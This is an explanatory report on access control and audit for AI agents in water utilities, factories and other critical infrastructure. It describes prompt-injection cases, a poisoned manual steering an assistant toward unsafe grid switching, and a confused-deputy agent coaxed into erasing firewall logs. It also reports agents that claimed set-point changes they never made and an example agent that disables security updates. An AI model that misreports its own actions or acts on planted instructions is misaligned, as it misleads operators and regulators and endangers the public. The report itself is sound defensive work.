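# Security priorities for AI agents in critical infrastructure, factories and military sites

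## Industrial control systems and where AI agents enter them

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, computers and machines that keeps a physical process, such as pumping water or generating electricity, within limits chosen by engineers. It is part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to information technology (IT), which handles email, billing and records. OT runs power grids, pipelines, railways, factories and the utilities of military bases. For most of OT's history, equipment followed fixed rules written by engineers. Owners are now adding AI models, some of them inside AI agents, which are software that uses a model to interpret a situation, choose actions and carry them out through tools.

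The harm a mistaken agent can do depends on which part of the system it can reach. A water utility is a good example because most of its parts are simple and the consequences of a mistake are easy to picture.

### A water utility, from sensor to control room

A hypothetical water utility supplies a town of 60,000 people. At its treatment works beside a river, a dosing unit adds chlorine to the water. A pumping station with three electric pumps refills two storage tanks on a hill above the town, and water runs from the tanks to the taps by gravity. Operators staff a control room day and night, and the utility's other employees work in an office building a few miles away.

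A pressure sensor at the bottom of one tank measures the water's depth from the weight of the water above it. A cable carries the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the depth with set points, which are target values that an engineer has stored in it. It starts a pump when the depth falls below 3.5 metres and stops it at 5.5 metres. In its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, NIST, the US standards institute, calls this pattern a control loop, in which a sensor measures, a controller computes a response, and an actuator (here the switch on the pump motor) changes the process, which the sensor then measures again. Such loops run without human involvement and repeat every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others.

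Operators work one level above the PLCs, using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to monitor and control a plant or network. A SCADA server in the control room polls each PLC at a fixed interval (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples) and displays the results, such as a depth of 4.2 metres in tank one and that pump two is running. If the depth leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds. The operator can then change a set point or start a pump manually, and the command travels back to the PLC along the same path. If the radio link to the pumping station fails, a PLC with this kind of local logic keeps filling the tank according to its last set points, so the town still has water even though the operators can no longer monitor the tank.

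A database called a historian keeps the readings for later study. Office staff use copies to plan maintenance, forecast demand and write reports for the regulator.

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which divides them into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, wrote guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) with seven partner agencies. It lists AI uses that exist or look feasible at each level.

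| Purdue level | In the water utility | AI uses at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Depth and chlorine sensors, pumps, valves | Supply the data that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs at the pumping station and the dosing unit | Small pre-trained models inside some newer PLCs, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA screens in the control room | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
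| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Forecasts of maintenance needs, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, email, planning, personnel | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, analysis of OT and IT data together |

The levels are a map of functions. As a barrier they are weaker, since remote access and cloud connections cut across them.

### Safety, security and the need to keep running

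Control engineers distinguish safety from security. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" only for protection from physical harm to people or property, and specifically for functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on equipment and software responding correctly to hazards. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. In practice, it means protection against tampering and misuse.

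A chlorine valve that sticks open is a safety failure, even if nobody intended it. An intruder who copies network diagrams from the SCADA server causes a security failure without immediately hurting anyone. An intruder who raises the chlorine set point causes both kinds of failure. NIST's list of possible OT incidents also includes sending false information to operators, either to disguise an unauthorised change or to provoke a wrong response. In the second case, a well-meaning operator does the damage by trusting the false information.

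The two aims can also collide. An office computer that locks itself after three wrong passwords is doing its job. A control-room screen that does so during a chlorine leak is a hazard. NIST is blunt about the order of priority: any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. (Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate control system whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state when it crosses set limits.)

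OT owners usually put safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality. Restarting a PLC at the wrong moment may stop a water utility's pumps, and a water main that loses pressure can draw in dirty groundwater through its leaks. Owners therefore schedule outages days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the owner both test each software update before installation, and the control system may need revalidation afterward.

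This caution is one reason the equipment stays in place so long. NIST puts the usual life of IT components at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Many older systems have no encryption, password protection or error log, and may lack the memory to add them. Controllers with so little memory cannot run a language model either. It is easier to bring AI into such a plant on a separate computer that uses data the old equipment already produces, which explains much of how AI is used in plants today.

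### What makes software an agent

CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and initiate autonomous actions using AI models. Read loosely, this definition almost covers the PLC that starts a pump at 3.5 metres. The same guidance counts the PLC's traditional "ladder logic" as a kind of AI that involves no machine learning, so a plant that "uses AI" according to a survey may not use machine learning. It is more useful to distinguish agents from PLCs by who decides the next step and when.

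In fixed automation, an engineer set the rules in advance. The programmable logic controller (PLC) gives the same response to the same reading every time, and an inspector can read the rule. A predictive model learns its rule from data, which makes the rule harder to inspect, but it outputs only a number or a label, such as tomorrow's demand or an 80 per cent chance that a bearing in pump two will fail within a month. Someone else has to act on that output. An agent is given a goal and chooses the steps itself. Told to keep the tanks above four metres at the lowest electricity cost, it might look up the demand forecast and the night tariff, find in the maintenance calendar that pump two is out of service on Thursday, write new set points for the other pumps and email the crew. No engineer specified that sequence, and the agent might choose a different one the next day, partly because developers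 usually build some randomness into the output of language models.

This flexibility requires giving agents more access. The Lithuanian water utility Kretingos vandenys decided against autonomous agents because they typically need broad, open-ended access to systems and databases, according to the mapping-software company Esri. The utility did not doubt that AI could do the tasks, but it built its workflow on n8n, a platform for fixed automation, so that its own staff decide exactly which data points reach the AI.

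*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of autonomous AI agents that make independent decisions, may hold private information, and interact either by communicating directly or by modifying a shared environment. The second kind of interaction is easy to overlook. Suppose the utility runs one agent that cuts electricity costs by pumping at night, and another that keeps water fresh by letting the tanks run low before each refill. The agents exchange no messages, but they interact through the water level in the tanks. On a hot evening with a large fire in town, their choices could leave too little water, even though each choice is sensible on its own. The paper calls security in such systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

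They also point out that modern agents communicate differently from older distributed systems. A PLC and a SCADA server exchange values in a rigid format, in which a field for depth can hold only a depth. Agents often communicate in free-form language, so their messages can contain anything, including instructions.

### Prompt injection

That openness makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text planted in its input as an instruction. For example, the utility's office might use an agent to summarise customer emails for the duty manager. A customer complains about low pressure and, in small grey type at the bottom, asks for any summary of the message to open with a rhyme about ducks. The agent follows the request, and the manager's summary the next morning opens with the rhyme.

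This happened without a break-in or a stolen password because the language model received the utility's instructions and the customer's email as one continuous text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish which sentences it should follow. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is immune to this trick because its input is a depth measurement rather than text, although a faulty or tampered-with sensor can still give it a wrong reading.

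The duck rhyme was harmless because the agent could only write summaries. The same method works on an agent that can do more, and the planted text could arrive in a contractor's work order or an equipment manual. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe prompt injection as a risk specific to AI and add that traditional risks remain, so an AI system in a plant needs both old and new protections.

### Where AI sits today

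According to the agencies' guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and language models at levels 4 and 5, the business levels, possibly on data that the utility has exported from the OT network. The agencies' table lists agents only at the business levels. These placements reflect the judgment of nine government bodies rather than measurements, and the table mixes established uses with potential ones.

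How much an AI system can do depends on both its Purdue level and whether it reads data, recommends a step, or acts.

**Reading data.** VA SYD, the regional water utility of southern Sweden, uses an AI system that analyses flow readings to find hidden leaks. Water Online (2026) reports that the system ranks suspected leaks by probability and likely impact, that staff no longer review raw sensor output by hand, and that the utility has documented reductions in lost water. The account draws on a case study by Siemens, which makes the system. The ranking is a mild form of advice about where to dig first, so this use is close to the next degree. If the ranking is wrong, a crew may dig where there is no leak.

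A **recommending** agent assembles the evidence and proposes a specific step, which a person approves or rejects. Water Online sketches a workflow like this, in which the distribution manager receives a "Review & Approve" notice, but presents VA SYD only as a precursor to it. Products of this kind are in development. Water Online's *Simplifying Complexity* (2026), an article supplied by the vendor Delta Bravo, reports that the US National Science Foundation put nearly $5 million into Aquaspec, an agentic product for utilities, in June 2025, and describes it as guiding operators with clear actions for each shift. Funding and a product description are weaker evidence than a utility's own record of use. The safety of this arrangement depends on the person who approves, and on whether they have the time and information to reject a proposal.

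**Acting.** The clearest documented case of agents taking action is office work at DC Water, the utility that serves the American capital, where agents do administrative tasks from start to finish. Its personnel staff used to pull lists of people to contact out of spreadsheets, track the outreach by hand and follow up. *An AI series* (2026), from the American Water Works Association (AWWA), quotes the utility's chief people officer as saying that an agent now does the whole job. Nearly 70 per cent of DC Water's employees use AI tools of some kind. All of the tasks AWWA describes belong to levels 4 and 5, where a mistake would probably cause little more than embarrassment.

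AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers water companies a design that brings an agent closer to the physical water system. Sensors feed a model that detects anomalies. An agent then consults a knowledge base, judges how serious the anomaly is, opens support tickets and sends alerts, by telephone if the problem is urgent. Opening a ticket is an action, but its effect on the water depends on what the person who reads it does. The AWS page describes how to build such a system but does not document one in service.

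There is little public information about agents that move equipment themselves. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that manufacturers, electric grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some organisations are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee names no sites and gives no numbers, but the claim is plausible, and as head of Dragos, which sells security monitoring for OT, Lee is well placed to hear of such projects. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with "active" AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

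### How good the adoption data are

Most percentages quoted for AI use in industry do not measure how many plants let AI, and agents in particular, influence physical equipment, which is the figure that matters here.

Government surveys have the best methods and the broadest questions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees. In November 2025 the Bureau widened its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any business function", so a rise across that date partly reflects the new wording. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) breaks the answers down by function. Firms that use AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52 per cent),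 strategy (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent); production and distribution are among the least common uses. About 117,000 businesses replied, but the response rate was only around 10 per cent, and firms that answer a survey about technology may differ from those that don't.

The figure for utilities appears higher in the European Union. Eurostat data in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* show that 34 per cent of electricity and utilities companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, against 20 per cent of all companies. This figure covers any use of AI, including image generation by a press office, so it does not measure how much AI utilities use in control rooms.

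*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 manufacturing establishments. It reports that 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI, and far fewer used it intensively. That is probably the soundest figure available for industry, but it describes 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Several smaller surveys cover the water sector. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, an older journal article, found that 12 of 49 randomly sampled large American utilities (24 per cent) had used AI, mostly in experimental or partial form. With so few utilities, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 56 per cent of respondents expected some benefit from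 generative AI and 49 per cent had no policy to govern AI use. The policy figure is more useful for security, because staff can start using these tools well before anyone has written rules for them.

Two publications from the summer of 2026 give different pictures of AI adoption in the water sector. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI. They're setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards, 2026) reports measurable results across 107 AI initiatives in five regions. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), based on a survey of 100 professionals, calls AI adoption in that field "almost nonexistent". These findings can both be true, because a count of initiatives doesn't show what share of utilities use AI. A few dozen utilities could account for a hundred projects while thousands of others have none. It also matters that Alexander is vice president for AI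 at Xylem, which sells water technology.

Security vendors have a similar interest. *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is a survey report by the trade publication Industrial Cyber, distributed by Nozomi Networks, which sells OT monitoring. One of the report's stated aims is to assess where the market will move over the next 6 to 12 months. Lee's article urges readers to deploy monitoring built for OT before AI spreads further, and Dragos sells such monitoring. The vendors may still be right, and they see inside more plants than most researchers do. But people who buy or follow OT security products are a poor sample of all plant owners, and vendors have little reason to publicise a finding that little is happening.

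The Water Research Foundation's *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* (2026), a call for research proposals issued in March, is probably the source with the least stake in how AI agents in the water sector are judged. The foundation wrote that utilities were just beginning to pilot specific uses of agents, and that a full study of whether one utility's results carry over to another was not yet feasible. It offered up to $200,000 for a team to test generative AI at more utilities, catalogue the agents already in use across the sector and reproduce one simple agent application somewhere new. Proposals were due in May 2026 and the work should take 15 months from the start of the contract, so the catalogue is unlikely to be complete before the second half of 2027.

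## Why higher stakes put access control and audit first

Access control means deciding which actions an agent may take and blocking the rest. Audit means keeping and checking records, so that an investigator can later work out what an agent did and on whose authority. Both are useful in any office. The case for putting them first in a waterworks, a factory or a military base has four premises:

1. A wrong action can injure people or wreck equipment, and nobody can take it back.
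2. An agent may act differently on the same input, so no set of tests covers its behaviour.
3. People may have little time to intervene.
4. Operators must be able to show a regulator what happened.

Where these conditions hold, a plant's owner can't count on predicting what an agent will do, or on catching each mistake as it happens. A limit on the agent's actions still works when the prediction was wrong, and a good record survives even if everybody missed the mistake. The owner therefore has to rely more on limits and records than an office would, though better models and tests are still useful.

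Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries took a similar view in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly on 1 May 2026. They wrote that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

### Harm that nobody can undo

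When an office agent emails the wrong people, someone can apologize, but an agent's mistake in a physical system can have effects that correcting the setting doesn't undo. If an agent at the hypothetical water utility triples the chlorine dose, an operator can restore the set point in seconds, but by then some of the overdosed water has left the treatment works.

Many actions in a plant are easy to reverse. For example, starting a pump half an hour early wastes a little electricity. The premise therefore applies to only some permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise owners to classify agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

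Plants already have equipment to stop accidents of this kind, which weakens the premise. A dosing unit, for example, may have a hard-wired cut-out that stops the chlorine pump at a high reading, whatever command the SCADA software sends. Such equipment may well be the best protection on the site, but engineers design it for the hazards on their list. A chlorine cut-out would not respond to tanks running low on the evening of a large fire. Safety devices also usually work by shutting equipment down, so an agent that keeps triggering the cut-out could leave the town without treated water even though every device works as designed.

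People can also change the protection itself. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, considers a power-grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendors' advice. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching step, and a hurried operator accepts it. The step may alter protection settings and strain neighbouring systems. Safety equipment limits harm only while access control stops both the agent and anyone following its advice from changing the equipment's settings.

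### The same input, a different action

An agent may respond differently to identical prompts because of built-in randomness. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also mention differences in the other text the agent works with and changing data from its surroundings.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by giving 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the same tasks five times each. One set of tasks involved web browsing and handling files, and the other involved airline customer service. The paper scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

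Consistency was low across all the models. The researchers turned off the randomness in each model's choice of words wherever the developer allowed it. Developers of "reasoning" models generally don't, so some of the variation in those models may come from that randomness. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a job in more ways. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which may not matter when changing a flight but matters a good deal when opening a valve and starting a pump.

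These were office tasks, so the exact scores don't apply to a plant. They still give reason to doubt that an agent that passes a test once will behave the same way later. Testing is also harder in a plant because equipment that runs continuously leaves few opportunities for it, as Thapa and colleagues point out.

All this could be taken as an argument for putting effort into better models instead of permissions, and there is real evidence for that view. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer rule violations in the most recent models. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents on the records of an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Giving the agents a well-organised text about the plant's equipment raised the share of trials that avoided the most tempting misjudgement from about 60 to 80 per cent, a large gain for the effort of writing it.

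It still leaves one trial in five. Averages can also hide the worst cases. An agent might behave well 99 per cent of the time and catastrophically in the rest, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They didn't test deliberate attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model.

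Limits need not reduce performance much. In a second experiment, Joo and Kim let agents change one set point on the running plant. Separate software checked every command against a list of permitted set points, a permitted range, and caps on the size of each change and on the cumulative change. The agents knew their goal, such as bringing the air's humidity into a certain band, but learned the limits only when a command was blocked. Over 14 runs they sent 61 commands, of which the software blocked 25. Fifteen of the blocked commands named a set point that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded the cumulative cap, and one was too large a step. The agents still reached the goal in 12 of the 14 runs.

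Eleven of the 15 forbidden requests were for the chilled-water set point, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting along with another setting. The agents were trying to use a sensible control that they had not been given. Telling them the limits would probably have reduced the number of blocked commands, and a slow air handler with one adjustable set point is an easy test. Even so, the test provides direct evidence from real equipment, which is rare in this field.

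### Little time to step in

How long people have to respond depends on the process. In Joo and Kim's plant, the humidity reached its band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. A storage tank drains over hours, while a protective relay on a power grid acts in a fraction of a second.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Thapa and colleagues observe that people securing infrastructure have long assumed that decisions happen at human speed. They also discuss automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. An operator with ten minutes and forty alarms may approve a step without examining it properly, so requiring human approval doesn't guarantee an independent check.

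Attackers shorten the time further. CISA warned on 30 November 2026 that attackers' AI agents use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more organisations (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). In an isolated laboratory test, agents got from the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

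In August the NCSC advised organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately. Digit reports that the advice also ties the degree of human involvement to the possible consequences, so people may approve each action beforehand, watch and intervene, or stay out entirely. A halt is only useful if the plant can run without the agent. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure is third-hand, from an industry coalition's report summarised by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. "Manual" there probably means without the control system as a whole, whereas a utility that switches off an agent today still has its PLCs. Running without the agent may become harder as operators lose practice at the work it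 took over.

Strict permissions can also delay the response to an emergency. If a main bursts at two in the morning, the agent might identify the right isolation valve but have no permission to close it, while the engineer on call lives forty minutes away. NIST's rule that no security measure may impair safety applies to permissions as much as to passwords.

Engineers can deal with much of this in advance. They can work out the worst result of closing that valve by mistake, perhaps one district without water for an hour, and grant the permission on that basis. They can also set up emergency permissions that a person switches on and that expire automatically. An agent should never be able to switch on these permissions because of something it has read, since an attacker would write "this is an emergency". Some urgent repairs will still have to wait for a human.

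### Answering to a regulator

After a chlorine incident, a regulator will want to know who changed the set point, when, and on whose authority. Engineers can replay a PLC's decision by feeding it the same reading, but they can't do this with an agent, so much of the investigation depends on records made at the time.

Those records are often poor. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on agents that respond to plant faults, reports that actions rarely come with an auditable trace or explicit checks against the plant's interlocks, and proposes a design that supplies both. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that fragmented logs can make it hard to assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance when several agents share a task. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with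 rogue agents, which cover reporting among other subjects, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

An agent's reports of its own actions can be wrong, so operators need a separate record. Joo and Kim found that in at least four of the 14 live runs, the agent reported set-point changes it had not made. In one run, it sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice it noticed that the set point had not moved and attributed this to the plant. The researchers could tell what had happened because the separate software recorded every command, whether accepted or blocked.

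In a run, between 24 and 68 per cent of one model's factual claims had no support in the evidence available to it at that point, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for a stronger model. This also supports the case for better models, but even 4 per cent is too much for an account that a regulator has to rely on.

None of this stops an accident, and even a perfect log of a chlorine overdose doesn't prevent the overdose. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, has a rule, "don't monitor without control", where control means the ability to press stop. For actions nobody can undo, a limit should come even before the monitoring that Lee would put first, because a log helps only after someone reads it.

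Records help prevent the next incident. From the 11 requests for the chilled-water set point, an engineer would see which permission the agent keeps requesting, and could then grant it or explain the restriction. A utility can use a record of a planted instruction to trace how the instruction got in.

### What an error rate leaves out

Suppose the water utility's agent takes 500 actions a day and one action in 10,000 is a harmful error. The expected number of harmful errors is 500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05 a day, or one every 20 days.

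Most of those actions are emails, support tickets and database queries. If only 2 per cent of the actions, 10 a day, can reach equipment, and errors are equally common in both groups, the expected number of harmful errors involving equipment is 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 a day, or one every 1,000 days. The other actions still produce a harmful error about every three weeks, but those errors don't reach equipment.

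This is a good reason to keep most of an agent's work away from equipment. But even if such errors occur on average once every 1,000 days, a utility has roughly a 31 per cent chance of at least one in the first year. Fifty utilities with the same agent would together expect one every 20 days.

The calculation also treats errors as accidents spread evenly over everything the agent does. If p(a) is how often the agent wrongly takes action a, and h(a) is the harm that follows, then expected accidental harm is the sum of p(a) × h(a) over all the agent's possible actions. An action the agent very rarely takes by mistake therefore adds little unless its harm is enormous. But an attacker who gains control of the agent picks the permitted action with the largest h(a), so the harm doesn't depend on the agent's error rate.

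Suppose somebody gave the agent permission to change the chlorine set point for a trial last spring, and the agent has used it once since. This permission hardly affects the 1,000-day interval between accidents, but it is the first one an attacker would want. Removing it would eliminate the worst outcome an attacker could cause through the agent. Halving the error rate with a better model would instead double the interval to 2,000 days, but an attacker who took over the agent could still do as much harm as before.

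A model that usually resists manipulation offers limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If the agent ignores 999 out of 1,000 planted instructions, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Some AI companies have admitted that prompt injection may never be solved, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*. In its *Cyber chief* announcement of November 2026, the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

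Permissions have to cover sequences as well as single actions. Starting or stopping a pump once is harmless, but doing both every few seconds can send pressure waves through a main and burst it. The software in Joo and Kim's plant enforced a waiting time between changes and a cap on their total, which rules out such sequences.

An agent's permissions limit only the harm an attacker can do through the agent, and only while enforcement works. The NCSC warned, in advice that Mascellino describes, that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. The permissions also don't stop an attacker who can reach the PLCs by another route.

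### Whether agents belong there at all

If agents are this hard to predict, the simplest course is to keep them out, and the research largely supports doing so for direct control of equipment. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, finds "no guarantees" where the model itself is the controller, and considers that arrangement suitable only rarely, in slow plants that tolerate delay. For safety-critical work, the survey prefers a design that keeps an existing certified controller in charge and lets the model adjust some of that controller's parameters within explicit bounds, which are a form of access control.

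A complete ban on agents is hard to enforce. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval, for instance to troubleshoot a fault or write code. A utility that bans agents still needs access limits to enforce the ban and records to detect violations. A ban also gives up some useful help. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC expects significant benefits where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low risk.

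### Low-risk tasks in mission-critical places

The May 2026 guidance takes the same middle position. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly covers IT environments and agents built on language models. For governance in OT, the agencies refer readers to the earlier guidance by CISA and its partners.

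They sort the risks into five categories, which the water utility can illustrate:

| Risk category | What can go wrong | In the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, so one compromise does more damage | The agent that summarises customer emails can also write set points |
| Design and configuration | The set-up contains flaws before work begins | The system checks a contractor's tool once, at start-up, and never again |
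| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | Told to avoid downtime, an agent disables security updates because they need a restart |
| Structure | Connected agents and tools pass errors along | A forecasting agent invents a demand figure and the pumping agent accepts it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Four agents' logs don't show which of them raised the chlorine dose |

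The agencies treat privilege as a key concern and write that an agent's privileges "directly determine" how much risk it can introduce. In one of their scenarios, an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive access to approve payments. They advise organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

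The same introduction opens with the statement that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still contained both statements after a September revision.

The two don't strictly contradict each other, because one describes what organisations do and the other advises what they should do. Most likely, some organisations have gone further than the agencies would like. CyberScoop read it that way, reporting that critical infrastructure and defence organisations already use agents without sufficient safeguards. An agent can also do low-risk work for a mission-critical organisation, as DC Water's personnel agent does. The agencies don't name the capabilities they mean or say how many organisations are involved,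 so the statement is weak evidence that agents are anywhere near physical equipment.

Elsewhere in the document, the agencies also assume that some readers will go beyond low-risk tasks. They recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, and they want high-stakes actions to require agreement among several agents plus a human's approval. The approval rule would have little purpose if every owner stuck to low-risk work. "Only low-risk tasks" is therefore best read as a starting point that owners can move beyond under certain conditions.

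The guidance sets no threshold for "low risk", and a task's name is a poor guide to its risk because the risk also depends on what the agent can access. Summarising customer emails, for example, is low risk only if the agent cannot change the chlorine set point.

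## Identity and permissions for a single agent

Two checks should prevent the email agent from changing the chlorine set point. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether the requester is allowed to make it. A utility's SCADA server might correctly identify the email agent but still carry out a command that the agent should not be allowed to give.

### Roles, attributes and least privilege

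Most organisations authorise people by job. In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "control-room operator", and everybody in that role gets them. Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow each request using facts such as the person, the equipment and the time. For example, a role rule might let operators change pump set points, while an attribute rule might let them do so only during their own shift and only if the pump is not out for maintenance. Attribute rules are more precise, but they produce wrong decisions whenever the shift roster or maintenance calendar is wrong.

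Under either model, engineers aim for least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the access its task needs. A principal is a person, agent or service that has its own identity and can hold permissions. A companion rule, complete mediation, requires a check on every operation that accesses a protected resource.

Both rules are decades old and rest on an assumption that doesn't hold for agents. According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), sixty years of access-control models assume that trusted code fixes the set of requests in advance. A billing program reads the same tables every night, so an administrator can grant it access to those tables. An agent chooses its requests as it works. Asked why tank two fills slowly, it might read the depth history, start a pump and watch the level, or send the readings to a contractor's online service for analysis. Any of these might answer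 the question, but the second changes the plant and the third sends data outside the company.

People often use "access" to cover several distinct things. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a policy unit that allows one specific operation. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive operation. Having a tool available doesn't give an agent any of these. A permission at one boundary also doesn't carry over to the next, so an agent that may read a network diagram isn't automatically allowed to email it.

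Least privilege for agents therefore needs several settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which values the agent may pass to it, how much of the result the agent gets back, and how much authority a helper agent may receive. The utility's email agent should see no SCADA tool at all. Its pumping agent needs one, limited to certain pumps and a set range of depths.

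Asking a person to approve an agent's actions is probably a weak substitute for these controls. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve that often are probably not reading each request closely. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a programming assistant for PLCs that requests approval more selectively. It has four levels of tool access, from text-only advice to deployment, and code reaches the PLC only after an engineer explicitly confirms. The demonstration plant sorts coloured discs, so a mistake there would do little harm.

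### What goes wrong with a borrowed account

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an existing account. This can cause problems when the account belongs to a person, as an incident involving Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, showed in December 2025. The incident interrupted one AWS service, Cost Explorer. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

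Amazon's statement is a reasonable defence of the tool on these facts, but it also shows the problem with letting an agent use an engineer's account. An employer gives an engineer broad permissions because it trusts the engineer to judge when to use them. An agent on the same account gets those permissions but doesn't have the engineer's judgement.

It also becomes harder to establish who is accountable. If the log records a change to the chlorine set point under an operator's name, a regulator can't tell from it whether the operator or the agent made the change.

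A service's account has a different weakness, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate with an agent that installs software patches. The organisation gives the agent broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider without special rights asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because someone without the authority for an action has induced a trusted agent to use its own. The log then shows a trusted account taking a permitted action. If other programs share the account, the owner can't cut off the agent without cutting them off too.

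### Keys, expiry dates and a register

The agencies advise developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. For example, an engineer at the water utility could create a pair of mathematically linked keys for the pumping agent. The private key stays with the software that runs the agent, outside the text that the language model reads, and the public key goes into a certificate that the utility signs. When the agent contacts the historian, the historian sends a new random number, the agent's software signs it with the private key, and the historian checks the signature against the certificate. Because the number changes each time, an intruder can't impersonate the agent by replaying a recorded exchange.

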